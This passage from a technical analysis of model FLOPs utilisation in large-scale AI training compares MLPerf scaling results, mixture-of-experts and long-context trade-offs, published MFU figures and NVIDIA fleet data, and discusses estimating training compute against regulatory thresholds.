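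MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) includes CoreWeave's times for training DeepSeek-V3 on three sizes of GB300 cluster. Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026) gives a scaling efficiency of about 97% for DeepSeek-V3 on Vera Rubin GPUs in the next round, v6.1. Scaling efficiency is the speed-up divided by the increase in GPUs. The table also includes NVIDIA's 2025 results for Llama 3.1 405B on its Blackwell GPUs. The last three columns are calculated from the published times and efficiencies. The final column shows how much each added GPU contributed compared with the average GPU in the smaller cluster.

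| Benchmark and system | GPUs | Minutes | Speed-up | GPU-hours | Work per added GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Vera Rubin (v6.1) | 256 → 1,024 | 16 → 4.1 | 3.9× | 1.03× | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Blackwell (v5.1) | 2,560 → 5,120 | 18.8 → 10 | 1.9× | 1.06× | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB300 (v6.0) | 2,048 → 4,096 | 5.54 → 3.09 | 1.8× | 1.12× | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB300 (v6.0) | 4,096 → 8,192 | 3.09 → 2.02 | 1.5× | 1.31× | 53% |

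CoreWeave's own training times show diminishing returns, although it calls its scaling "near-linear" and says that customers can train faster without them. Each minute saved by going from 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs took about 535 extra GPU-minutes, while each minute saved by going from 4,096 to 8,192 took about 3,640, nearly seven times as many. Overall, going from 2,048 to 8,192 GPUs made training 2.7 times as fast and used 46% more GPU-hours.

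These results make the 4,096-to-16,384 example look fairly realistic. CoreWeave kept 90% of its original speed per GPU after one doubling and 69% after two, while MFU in the example falls to 89% and then 67% of its starting value. Cisco reported scaling efficiency of 76–80% when it doubled its GPUs on smaller language models, so each added GPU did 52–60% as much work as the average GPU did before the doubling.

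The Vera Rubin result is much better because it comes from a smaller cluster and a newer chip with faster links. Going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs cut the time by three-quarters for only 3% more GPU-hours, so a team that cares even a little about speed should choose the larger cluster. But that efficiency doesn't hold at 10,000 GPUs. NVIDIA's fastest DeepSeek-V3 result in the same round used 10,240 GB300s, even though NVIDIA (2026) reported that a thousand Vera Rubin GPUs were about twice as fast as the same number of GB300s.

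Comparing results from different rounds would make scaling look better than it is. Llama 3.1 405B took 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell GPUs in November 2025 and 7.07 minutes on 8,192 in June 2026. The apparent 88% efficiency on 1.6 times as many GPUs includes software improvements made between the two rounds. NVIDIA reports that its software alone raised DeepSeek-V3 training speed on GB300s from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per GPU in three months.

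Time to a quality target also depends on settings unrelated to scaling. Hewlett Packard Enterprise trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single GB300 rack in 475 minutes. It cut this to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, and to 50 minutes by also reducing the global batch size. These entries were in MLPerf's Open division, which allows such changes. Because the hardware was the same, the 50-minute run used about a tenth of the GPU-hours of the 475-minute run. Before renting more accelerators to save time, a team should check that its batch size and warm-up suit its current cluster.

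MLPerf results are good evidence of how speed changes with the number of GPUs, but weaker evidence that finishing sooner is worth the money. Entrants use their fastest times to advertise hardware and cloud services, and the runs are tiny. CoreWeave's 8,192-GPU entry used about 276 GPU-hours, while Beam's pretraining took about 3 million. An extra 87 GPU-hours is a trivial expense for a record, but the same 46% increase would add about 1.4 million GPU-hours to Beam's pretraining.

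### Displaced experiments

If a team can't rent more accelerators, it has to take them from other work. The market price of device-hours is then misleading, because the team gives up whatever that work would have produced.

Suppose the team in the example owns 16,384 accelerators. If the training run uses 4,096 of them for 100 days, the other 12,288 are free for experiments. If the run uses all of them, it finishes in 37.5 days, but no experiments can run until then. The whole cluster is free for the remaining 62.5 days. This leaves 17% fewer device-hours for experiments over the 100 days. The pause may hurt more than the lost device-hours, because researchers can't test anything during it.

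The loss matters because experiments use most of the computing at AI companies. Epoch AI compared research and development spending at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs used a minority of the compute budget at each. A less efficient final run therefore takes a limited amount of compute from other work. If the final run would normally use 20% of the budget, a 50% increase in its device-hours raises its share to 30% and cuts the share left for experiments by one-eighth, from 80% to 70%.

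Whether that is a good exchange depends partly on how efficiently the experiments run. If they would reach 45% MFU, moving 12,288 accelerators to a run where their marginal utilisation is 25% loses almost half of their useful arithmetic. But small jobs often have low MFU too. The 608 training jobs that Pedersen and colleagues measured at NVIDIA averaged about 25%, so moving accelerators from jobs like those would lose no arithmetic. However, a FLOP in an experiment that changes the design of the next model may be worth far more than one in the final run.

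Accelerators may also have become less scarce relative to the size of any one run. In an analysis of why OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI pointed out that companies kept building data centres while the growth in training compute slowed. That makes it easier to find accelerators for a large run, but it doesn't show that researchers have all the compute they want for experiments. A team whose researchers are queueing for GPUs should value each device-hour at what it is worth to those researchers, which could be several times the rental price.

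### Failures on a larger cluster

A larger cluster breaks down more often, and each breakdown stops every accelerator in it. If the failure rate per accelerator and the recovery time stay the same, quadrupling the accelerators, as in the example, would quadruple the share of time lost.

Beam's 6,144-GPU run, with its goodput of 73.2% early on and 92.3% later, gives a rough idea of how serious this could be. Scaling the lost time in proportion to the number of accelerators gives these estimates for the example:

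| | 4,096 accelerators | 16,384 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 100 days | 37.5 days |
| Interruptions as in Beam's later phase | 105 days | 47 days |
| Interruptions as in Beam's early phase | 122 days | 131 days |

With the later goodput, the larger cluster is still much faster, but it uses 1.8 times the device-hours instead of 1.5. With the early goodput, it finishes after the smaller one. The early-goodput row is probably too pessimistic, because some of Beam's early problems were presumably software faults that wouldn't increase with the number of GPUs. A team that quadruples its cluster still needs to recover about four times as fast, or fail a quarter as often per accelerator, to keep the same goodput.

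According to CoreWeave, a few underperforming servers, a slow GPU, a misconfigured network card or overheating can stall a cluster of 8,192 GPUs even without a crash. Before its MLPerf runs, CoreWeave checked that firmware matched across the machines, confirmed clock speeds and power limits, and looked for failing hardware and weak network links. The benchmark provides little evidence about crashes because the runs are so short. At Beam's average rate of about one recovery per 1,200 GPU-days, a two-minute run on 8,192 GPUs would have about a 1% chance of an interruption.

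### When more accelerators stop helping

At some size, n × MFU(n) stops rising, and adding accelerators makes the run slower. This would never happen if the only overhead were a fixed wait in each step, but CoreWeave's times suggest that the wait grows with the number of GPUs. Its results on 2,048 and 4,096 GPUs fit a fixed overhead of 0.64 minutes, which would imply a time of 1.87 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. The actual time was 2.02 minutes.

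If we add a term proportional to the number of GPUs, the curve fits all three times exactly. It reaches a minimum of about 1.8 minutes at around 14,000 GPUs, and a larger cluster would take longer. Going from 8,192 GPUs to that minimum would take about three-quarters more GPUs and save 14 seconds. These figures are only an illustration, because three measurements can't test a curve with three unknowns, and the minimum would be at a different cluster size for another model or network.

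A team that pays for its accelerators should stop adding them before the turning point, because marginal utilisation falls to zero there and the cost of each further day saved grows without limit. Before choosing a cluster size, the team could do short trial runs at two or three sizes and compare how long each takes to reach a given loss. This would show how fast the gains from adding accelerators are shrinking.

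## Which other design choices lower utilisation on purpose?

Finishing sooner is only one reason to accept a low MFU. Several choices about the model, training method and chips also lower it, and engineers usually know this when they make them. The most common is a mixture-of-experts design. This is probably one reason Beam ran at 21% while the dense Nemotron-4 340B reached 41%, though the runs also used different chips.

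### Mixture-of-experts models

An MoE model uses only a few of its experts for each token, but the cluster has to store, synchronise and update all of them. This overhead grows with the total number of parameters, while the useful arithmetic grows only with the active ones. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) call it the "capacity tax" in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*. Memory traffic also rises, because each expert handles only a fraction of the tokens and so each read of its weights serves fewer of them. Expert parallelism also requires chips to exchange tokens.

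A lower MFU is worth accepting if the model needs enough fewer FLOPs to reach the same quality. Tao and colleagues write this as a ratio, which for models trained on the same chips becomes:

$$\frac{\text{GPU-hours}_{\text{MoE}}}{\text{GPU-hours}_{\text{dense}}} = \frac{F_{\text{MoE}}}{F_{\text{dense}}} \times \frac{\text{MFU}_{\text{dense}}}{\text{MFU}_{\text{MoE}}}$$

F is the number of FLOPs each model needs to reach the target. If the MoE model needs half as many as the dense model, it uses fewer GPU-hours as long as its MFU is more than half the dense model's. For example, with an MFU of 25% against the dense model's 40%, it would use 20% fewer GPU-hours.

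*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) compared a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters to MoE models with two and four experts per layer, using the same total number of parameters and the same training compute. The MoE models needed 36% and 61% fewer FLOPs per token, respectively, so they could train on about 1.6 and 2.6 times as many tokens. Both reached a lower loss than the dense model. A scaling law fitted to more than 280 training runs predicts that, for a fixed amount of training compute, more experts always help if the team also adjusts the model's size and the number of tokens. Memory limits can reverse this. With 10²⁴ FLOPs of training compute, the law predicts that a dense model is best if the finished model has to fit on one H100, and that 16 experts are best if it can use eight.

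*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger saving at Ant Group. The team trained a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and an MoE model with 0.85 billion active parameters on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model used less than a seventh of the FLOPs, yet the final losses differed by only about 0.01, and it averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks against the dense model's 44.0. By the formula above, it would also have used fewer GPU-hours unless its MFU was below a seventh of the dense model's, for example below 6% if the dense model's was 42%.

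The sevenfold figure may not apply to every run, because both models were small for the amount of data. Under Ludziejewski and colleagues' law, the best dense model for just over a quarter of the dense run's compute would be three times as large and trained on only 89 billion tokens. Tian and colleagues also acknowledge that they counted theoretical FLOPs, which leave out differences in running time.

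*EMO* (2026), on adding experts to a model during training, and *MoRE* (2026), on a design with many experts that each need little compute, also measured those differences. Each compares MoE models that do the same arithmetic per token but have different numbers of experts, so any extra time per step lowers MFU.

| Comparison at equal active FLOPs | Extra time per step | Relative fall in MFU |
|---|---|---|
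| *EMO*: 8 → 128 experts, 1.1 billion active parameters | 8% | 7% |
| *EMO*: 8 → 128 experts, 4 billion active parameters | 72% | 42% |
| *MoRE*: 5–6 times as many total parameters, 4 GPUs | 15–42% | 13–30% |

These penalties are much smaller than a sevenfold saving in FLOPs. But they do not include the gap between a dense model and the smaller MoE model in each pair, and a cluster of thousands of GPUs would add more communication than these tests did.

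Developers seem to think the trade-off is worthwhile, since they keep making their models sparser. Between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, total parameters rose from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion, while active parameters rose only from 37 billion to 49 billion.

However, some of the lost utilisation brings no benefit. In *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration*, Sun and Waleffe (2026) started from an NVIDIA design with 31.5 billion parameters and 23 MoE layers. They cut the MoE layers to eight, gave each one more and wider experts, and put dense layers and Mamba layers between them. Total and active parameters stayed almost the same, but training took 33.3% fewer GPU-hours and the average benchmark score rose slightly. Because the amount of arithmetic was roughly unchanged, this is equivalent to a relative increase in MFU of about 50%.

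The new layout can make training unstable because it puts several layers that mix information between tokens next to each other. In a test with very small models, a stack of seven attention layers diverged, while a stack of Mamba layers trained smoothly. The result therefore applies to models that can use Mamba or something similar. Sun and Waleffe's largest model was also about a sixteenth of the size of Beam.

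### Long contexts

After pretraining, Reflection put Beam through a stage it calls midtraining, partly to teach the model to use long documents. The first part used 850 billion tokens in sequences of up to 32,000 tokens (32K), and the second used 100 billion tokens in sequences of up to 512K. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the median MFU was 13.7% at 32K and 7.7% at 512K, compared with a steady 21% in pretraining.

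The report warns readers to check that the figures count tokens the same way and include the same phases before treating these differences as differences in efficiency. For example, in midtraining Reflection kept each document whole instead of cutting it where a sequence ended, because this gave better results, and filled the leftover space with padding tokens, which teach the model nothing. Counting those tokens gives a higher MFU than leaving them out.

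Attention may matter more, because Reflection's formula leaves out its FLOPs, which grow with the length of the document. Beam has eight or nine layers that attend to the whole document. For a document that fills a 512K sequence, the causal count for those layers is about 155–175 billion FLOPs per token, more than the 140 billion for the parameters. Including these attention FLOPs would raise the 7.7% to 16–17%. The same correction at 32K would raise the 13.7% to just under 15%, so utilisation could even be higher at the longer context. The real correction at 512K must be smaller, because 35% of that data came from earlier stages with shorter sequences. But it is large enough that the fall from 13.7% to 7.7% may be a poor measure of how hard the GPUs were working.

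Even taken at face value, the low utilisation added few GPU-hours, because midtraining was short. The GPU-hours below are estimates from the token counts and Reflection's formula.

| Stage | Tokens | Median MFU | GPU-hours at that MFU | GPU-hours at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 850 billion | 13.7% | 107,000 | 70,000 |
| 512K | 100 billion | 7.7% | 22,000 | 8,000 |

The shortfall from 21% utilisation comes to about 51,000 GPU-hours, or 2% of the computing time used for pretraining. In return, Beam can handle contexts of up to a million tokens.

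The greater drawback may be lower quality on some tasks. Reflection found that long-context data consistently improved scores on long-context benchmarks such as RULER but lowered scores on others by varying amounts. It tried different mixtures and settled on 50% naturally long documents, 15% synthetic long-context exercises and 35% data from earlier stages. These results come from the company's own tests, and the best mixture may differ for other models.

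### Recomputing activations

Recomputation saves memory but lowers MFU. Tao and colleagues measured this trade-off on an MoE model running on four NVIDIA B300 GPUs. Recomputing every block cut activation memory by nearly two-thirds and peak memory by about a quarter, but reduced throughput by about a fifth.

Each step took about 25% longer, somewhat less than the 30–40% that NVIDIA's engineers measured in 2022. An MFU of 30% would therefore drop to 24%. HFU would rise slightly, to about 32%, if the chips repeated the whole forward pass.

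Recomputation saves memory, which lets a team train a larger model, or train on longer sequences, with the GPUs it has. Beam's pretraining needed no recomputation, but Reflection recomputed every activation when it later trained the model on long sequences the model had generated. Ai2 uses recomputation only for its larger configurations, which would not otherwise fit in memory. That seems the right policy, because if a model already fits, recomputation cuts training speed by a fifth and brings no benefit unless the team can use the spare memory for a larger batch or a better layout.

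A team could instead move activations to the host computer's memory and fetch them back for the backward pass, but on the machines Tao and colleagues used, recomputing them is faster. They calculated that one MoE block in their test produced 3.96 GB of activations in 10.3 milliseconds, or 384 GB per second, while the link to the host carries at most 63 GB per second. The GPU could therefore send away only about a sixth of its activations without falling behind, which would free less than a fifth of the memory that recomputation frees.

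Recomputation also limited Ai2's other options for raising utilisation. Its engineers wrote code that splits each batch in two, so that one half can communicate while the other computes. They could not use it for their largest models because it did not support recomputation or 8-bit numbers. For the others, it raised throughput by 1% in a matched test, which they decided did not justify the extra complexity.

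### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Reflection's configuration for Beam reached 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generating attempts. If the trainers ran at an assumed MFU of 20%, dividing their useful FLOPs by the peak of all 10,496 GPUs would give less than 4%. That would be a poor measure of the system, because it leaves out the work done by the other 82% of the GPUs.

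The trainers can also run short of data. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, but around 2% took more than an hour, and roughly one in five training steps included an attempt that had taken over six hours. Waiting for every attempt in a batch would have left the trainers idle for long periods. Reflection therefore let generation and training run at the same time, sent new weights to the generating GPUs after every step, and threw away attempts that passed a deadline.

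This keeps the trainers busier, but some attempts then come from an outdated version of the model. Reflection could start more attempts at once so that the trainers always had a batch ready, but more of the data would then be stale. The right number depended on the tasks, so throughout the run the company raised it when the trainers were waiting and lowered it when the data got too old. Reflection did not publish a test of how much fresher data helped, and its table of MFU figures stops at midtraining.

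Frequent updates also create extra work for the GPUs that generate attempts. When the weights change, these GPUs must process an attempt's whole history again at its next turn, because the intermediate results they saved came from the old weights. For much of the run, they processed more new input tokens than they generated.

Generating text makes poor use of a GPU's arithmetic units even when no one is waiting. To produce one token for one user, the GPU reads every active weight from memory and does only two FLOPs with each, which is one FLOP per byte with 16-bit weights. A modern GPU can do hundreds of FLOPs in the time it takes to read a byte. Serving many users at once lets them share each read of the weights, but the GPU must still read each user's saved context separately, and each reply arrives more slowly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, decoding a large MoE model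 leaves most of the GPU's compute idle.

Speculative decoding uses some of that idle compute. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps the ones it accepts. Beam's drafter proposes seven tokens at a time, and each check yields about four and a half tokens on average, including one from the large model itself. This made decoding 1.9 to 3 times faster. Speculative decoding also raises the utilisation of the arithmetic units, but part of the increase comes from work on rejected tokens, which the GPUs discard.

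Reflection spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning and reports that Beam's scores kept improving with more compute, with no sign of levelling off. That is a good reason to use the GPU-hours, although the evidence is the company's own and doesn't show whether a system with higher utilisation would have done better.

### Chips with more arithmetic than they can feed

Chip designers also affect MFU when they decide how much arithmetic to put on a chip relative to its memory and network. Suppose a chip spends 60% of each step on matrix multiplication and the rest waiting for data. If a new version doubles only the arithmetic speed, the step takes 30% less time, so training is 1.43 times as fast. An MFU of 40% would fall to 29%, because the peak has doubled. The buyer is still better off if the new chip costs less than 43% more. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they switched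 Mixtral to 8-bit numbers, which doubled the peak but made training only 1.3 times as fast.

Pedersen and other NVIDIA engineers write that the company has put its transistors mostly into matrix units, because these do much more arithmetic per cycle than general-purpose units for the same area of silicon. They add that the gap between the two kinds of unit has widened with every generation. From the V100 to the H100, peak matrix throughput on 16-bit numbers rose from 125 to 989 trillion FLOP/s, while general-purpose throughput rose far less.

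This is evidence that NVIDIA deliberately favours matrix arithmetic over other arithmetic. But Pedersen and colleagues do not compare matrix arithmetic with memory or network speed, so it would be a stretch to conclude from their paper that NVIDIA intends its chips to compute faster than their memory can supply data. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, since it advertises chips by their peak throughput and benefits if customers regard an MFU far below 100% as normal.

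The Ai2 calculation is better evidence of the imbalance because it comes from a customer. The B300 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak arithmetic speed on 16-bit numbers, but both chips use the same type of link to the host computer. Tao and colleagues estimate that activations come off the B300 about six times faster than the link can carry them, compared with about three times for the H100. This supports the view that arithmetic is growing faster than at least one of the connections that feed it. It does not show whether a more balanced chip at the same price would train models faster.

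### Synchronising less often

Other methods avoid lowering utilisation but risk making the model worse. In Local Adam, each copy of the model trains on its own for many steps instead of sharing gradients at every step. The copies then average their weights and the optimiser's two running averages. Each exchange is three times as large as a gradient exchange but happens far less often.

In *DES-LOC*, Iacob, Sani and colleagues (2025) give each of the three exchanges its own schedule. With typical settings, the running average of recent gradients loses half of its old information in about 14 steps, while the average of their squares takes between 700 and 7,000, so it needs less frequent synchronisation. For a simplified version of the method, Iacob and colleagues also prove that averaging the weights matters more for convergence than averaging the optimiser's state. Their method sends half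 as much data as Local Adam and 170 times less than ordinary data parallelism.

Sending less gradient data can raise MFU a lot where gradient exchange is the bottleneck. In the earlier example, 16,384 accelerators compute for half a second and wait for half a second in each step, with an MFU of 25%. If gradient exchange caused 0.4 seconds of the wait, sending 170 times less data would cut the step to 0.6 seconds and raise MFU to about 41%. The run would finish sooner unless the model then needed at least 66% more tokens to reach the same loss.

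Most clusters would gain less than this, because they already run much of the gradient exchange during the backward pass, and the method doesn't help with tensor or expert parallelism. It is better suited to training across distant data centres, one of the uses Iacob and colleagues propose.

DES-LOC's developers expected fully synchronised training to give the best quality and used it as the standard to match. They report that DES-LOC's benchmark results were competitive with it on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. That model trained on 40 billion tokens, about a six-hundredth of Beam's pretraining data, so small losses that build up over a long run might not have appeared. MFU would not reveal such losses either, because it would be just as high if the copies of the model had drifted apart.

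## What utilisation do real training runs report?

Most published figures for real training runs lie between about 20% and 55%. Averages over everything a company trains seem to be lower, and the only detailed ones, from NVIDIA, range from 17% to 25%. Part of the gap probably comes from which teams publish.

### Published runs

Google's PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, reached about 46% on 6,144 TPUs, according to the 2022 paper that introduced MFU. In 2024, ByteDance reported 55.2% for its MegaScale training system, running a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. Anthony and colleagues cite that run as an example of communication lowering utilisation, though the figure is one of the highest for a cluster of that size. Meta reported 38–43% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, also in 2024.

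The figures from 2025 and 2026 come from a more varied group of papers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives two MFU values for the same MoE model. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares small models with different numbers of experts. Three papers on other subjects mention MFU only when describing their computing: *Deep Ignorance* (2025), on filtering training data to make a model's safeguards harder to remove; *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), on building alignment into a model from the start of pretraining; and *Neurograf v1* (2026), on a family of Romanian language models.

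| Year | Model | Accelerators | MFU | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PaLM, dense, 540 billion parameters | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46% | Training speed at that scale |
| 2024 | MegaScale, dense, 175 billion | 12,288 GPUs | 55.2% | Training speed at that scale |
| 2024 | Nemotron-4, dense, 340 billion | 6,144 H100s | 41% | Training speed at that scale |
| 2024 | Llama 3, dense, 405 billion | Up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% | Range over several layouts |
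| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3, MoE, 671 billion (37 billion active) | 2,048 H800s | 43.7% or 38.9% | A test of two network designs, with full or causal attention |
| 2025 | *Deep Ignorance*, dense, 6.9 billion | H100s | 56% | Mean over all the project's runs |
| 2026 | *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 1.7 and 3 billion | 80 and 160 GH200s | 39–42% | Sustained speed |
| 2026 | *Neurograf v1*, 0.56 to 3.2 billion | 4 H100s | 48–52% | Typical speed after start-up |
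| 2026 | *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, 1 expert | – | 35.7% | Mean over matched runs |
| 2026 | The same, 32 experts | – | 22.0% | Mean over matched runs |
| 2026 | Beam, MoE, 501 billion (23 billion active) | 6,144 GB300s | 21% or 18% | Steady state, or average over all steps |

Hu's 86% for FP4 training is not in the table, because it measures FP4 speed against the BF16 peak.

### Which rows can be compared?

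Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 are the most similar pair. Both are dense models of several hundred billion parameters, trained on thousands of H100s in the same year, and both reached about 40% utilisation. That looks like a reasonable expectation for a well-run dense model of that period and scale.

*Neurograf v1*'s mid-sized dense models reached about 50% utilisation on four H100s, so going from four GPUs to thousands might lower a dense model's utilisation by around ten percentage points. This comparison is loose, because the large models also have wider matrices, which raise utilisation.

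MFU varies with model size even on four GPUs. In the Romanian family, throughput fell steadily from 664,000 tokens per second for the 160-million-parameter model to 45,000 for the 6-billion one, but MFU peaked at an intermediate size. By the 6-FLOPs-per-parameter rule, MFU was roughly 16% for the smallest model and roughly 41% for the largest. The smallest model had the lowest MFU, probably because its matrices are too small to keep the matrix units busy. The largest may have fallen below the peak because it was short of memory.

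The runs in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* show a similar effect. Both models trained on about 2 million tokens per step, but the larger one used twice as many GPUs, so each GPU processed half as many tokens. The larger model still had a higher MFU, 42% compared with 39%, because it needed more arithmetic per token.

The 56% in *Deep Ignorance* is measured against the H100's official peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The paper also gives 70% for the same runs, measured against 794.5 trillion, an estimate of what an H100 can sustain on matrix multiplication. The 70% is a sensible measure of how much room was left for improvement, but it should only be compared with figures that use the same denominator, and there are very few of those.

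*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* reports 100 comparisons between models matched by size, language coverage and length of training. Models with 4, 16 and 32 experts needed 1.17, 1.44 and 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as those with one. Mean MFU fell by a factor of 1.62 between one expert and 32, which accounts for nearly all the extra GPU-hours. These two rows are the fairest evidence in the table that an MoE design by itself lowers utilisation, because the same team ran both kinds of model.

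### DeepSeek-V3 and Beam

DeepSeek-V3 at first seems to contradict that, since its 43.7% is as high as the dense models' figures. Zhao and colleagues measured it by training the model on two differently wired networks, and found no meaningful difference between them (43.73% against 43.68%).

The reported utilisation can be checked against the paper's other numbers. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 tokens per second for each GPU. At the paper's estimate of about 250 billion FLOPs per token, each GPU did 385 trillion useful FLOP/s, which is 38.9% of the peak. This figure counts only causal attention, while the 43.7% counts full attention.

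Beam's 21% excludes attention. Counting DeepSeek-V3 the same way, at 6 FLOPs for each of its 37 billion active parameters, gives about 342 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 35%. So more than a third of the apparent gap between DeepSeek-V3's 43.7% and Beam's 21% comes from the difference in formulas.

Despite the rest of the gap, Beam's GPUs each did more useful work than DeepSeek's H800s. At 21% of a 2,250-trillion peak, each did about 472 trillion useful FLOP/s, nearly 40% more than an H800. The newer chip is faster in practice, but its peak has grown by even more. DeepSeek-V3 also did much of its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which an H800's peak is twice as high. Against that peak, DeepSeek-V3's 35% would be about 17%.

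DeepSeek also lost time to the pipeline bubble, which took 2.1 seconds, or 10%, of each 19.9-second step. The bubble was this large even though each step covered about 63 million tokens, a batch size that presumably allowed many microbatches.

### Who publishes a figure

These runs are a selected sample, because a team has to calculate its MFU and choose to publish it, and a team with a low MFU has little reason to do either. Most of the companies with the largest clusters publish no figure. ByteDance and NVIDIA published theirs partly to show how good their training software is.

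The measurements are also biased upwards, because most rows give the speed of a run when it is going well, without crashes or slow restarts. Only Beam's row gives both a steady-state figure and an average over all steps, and the average is three points lower. If other large runs lost a similar share to restarts, a steady-state figure of 41% would correspond to an average of about 35%.

### NVIDIA's fleet

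Pedersen and colleagues looked at jobs that had not been selected for publication. They found an average MFU of about 20% over two weeks, well below the 35–50% they consider healthy, but this average covers only the one in five workloads that reported MFU.

Their set of 608 H100 jobs, covering 26 users and 80 configurations, is more informative because it comes with a breakdown. MFU averaged 25.1%, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points. If the values followed a bell curve, fewer than one job in five would have reached 35%.

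The last column below shows how far the reported MFU was, on average, from the figure that NVIDIA derived from the chips' own counters.

| GPUs | Jobs | Mean MFU ± standard deviation | Average gap to the counters (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 28.7% ± 6.9 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% ± 3.3 | 12.2 |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% ± 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 128 | 48 | 24.3% ± 8.7 | 4.5 |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% ± 12.6 | 9.1 |
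| 288 | 65 | 40.1% ± 16.3 | 18.0 |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% ± 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 736 | 11 | 24.2% ± 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% ± 4.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% ± 9.1 | 4.1 |
| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4% ± 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% ± 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% ± 0.1 | 1.5 |

The average should exclude the 288-GPU row, because it includes the jobs whose FLOPs Megatron-LM overstated about threefold. The remaining jobs average about 23%.

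MFU doesn't fall steadily as the number of GPUs grows. It is about 24% at both 64 and 2,944 GPUs, while the 1,024-GPU jobs average 35% and the 1,536-GPU jobs 12%. This is consistent with the strong-scaling tests, in which a given model lost utilisation as its cluster grew, because here the models change from row to row. Differences between models and between users seem to matter more than the number of GPUs.

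The figures for the larger sizes probably come from only a few projects each. The nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, as one would expect if they were restarts of a single run. That makes 13.6% a reliable figure for that run but weak evidence about clusters of 5,888 GPUs in general. For the smallest jobs the problem is accuracy, as the gap for the 16-GPU jobs shows.

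The largest and most recent sample comes from NVIDIA's December 2026 post. The summary at the top reports measurements over 54.8 million GPU-hours, as much GPU time as about 18 Beam pretraining runs. General language-model training averaged 17.2% utilisation, and the best-tuned runs reached 30–40%. An AI model wrote the summary, and NVIDIA's page warns that such summaries may leave things out, so the figures need some caution.

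These Tensor Flop Utilization figures come from hardware counters and include recomputation, so the MFU of the same jobs would be equal or lower. The 17.2% figure would correspond to an MFU of about 13% if every job repeated its whole forward pass, and close to 17% with no recomputation.

The best-tuned runs in NVIDIA's fleet therefore reach about the same utilisation as the large runs that companies publish, and the average job reaches roughly half that. Many jobs in the fleet are presumably experiments that no one spent weeks optimising, so the average is a poor standard for a flagship run but a better guide to the utilisation of a company's research computing as a whole.

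### Estimating training compute from outside

People outside an AI company often want to know how many FLOPs went into a model. Some laws apply only above a certain amount, and forecasters use training compute to track progress. If the developer publishes the active parameters and the number of tokens, the count is straightforward and MFU plays no part in it. Otherwise an outsider has to work from the hardware:

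$$\text{training FLOPs} = \text{accelerators} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{MFU} \times \text{goodput}$$

Satellite images, power contracts and press releases can give a fair idea of the number of chips and sometimes the dates, but MFU and goodput are usually guesses.

Ignoring goodput, 100,000 H100s running at peak for 90 days would do 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. At an MFU of 40%, typical of the published dense runs, they would do 3.1 × 10²⁶. At 11%, the figure reported for the AI company xAI, they would do 8.5 × 10²⁵. The run would therefore exceed the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most capable models, at 40% but not at 11%.

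The estimate crosses the threshold at an MFU of 13%. That would be a very low figure in a technical report, but of NVIDIA's 1,536-GPU and 5,888-GPU jobs, one had an MFU above 13% and the other below. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and the exact dates could still not be sure which side of the threshold the model was on.

Reflection published enough about Beam to show how large the error from assuming a utilisation can be. An outsider who knew only that pretraining used 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days, and assumed 40% MFU, would estimate 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The count from Beam's tokens and active parameters is 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a third of that. Most of the difference comes from MFU, which averaged 18%. The rest comes from interruptions and from the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else.

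An outsider who assumes 8-bit instead of 16-bit training also doubles the estimated FLOPs for the same chips at the same utilisation. A threshold written only in operations counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

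Anthropic's statement does not support the conclusion that the estimators assumed too high an MFU. The company did not publish its MFU, its cluster sizes or the length of its runs, and an estimate can be too high for many other reasons. The ceiling is also compatible with different MFUs. A total of 10²⁶ FLOPs takes 117 days on 25,000 H100s at 40% MFU, or on 50,000 at 20%.

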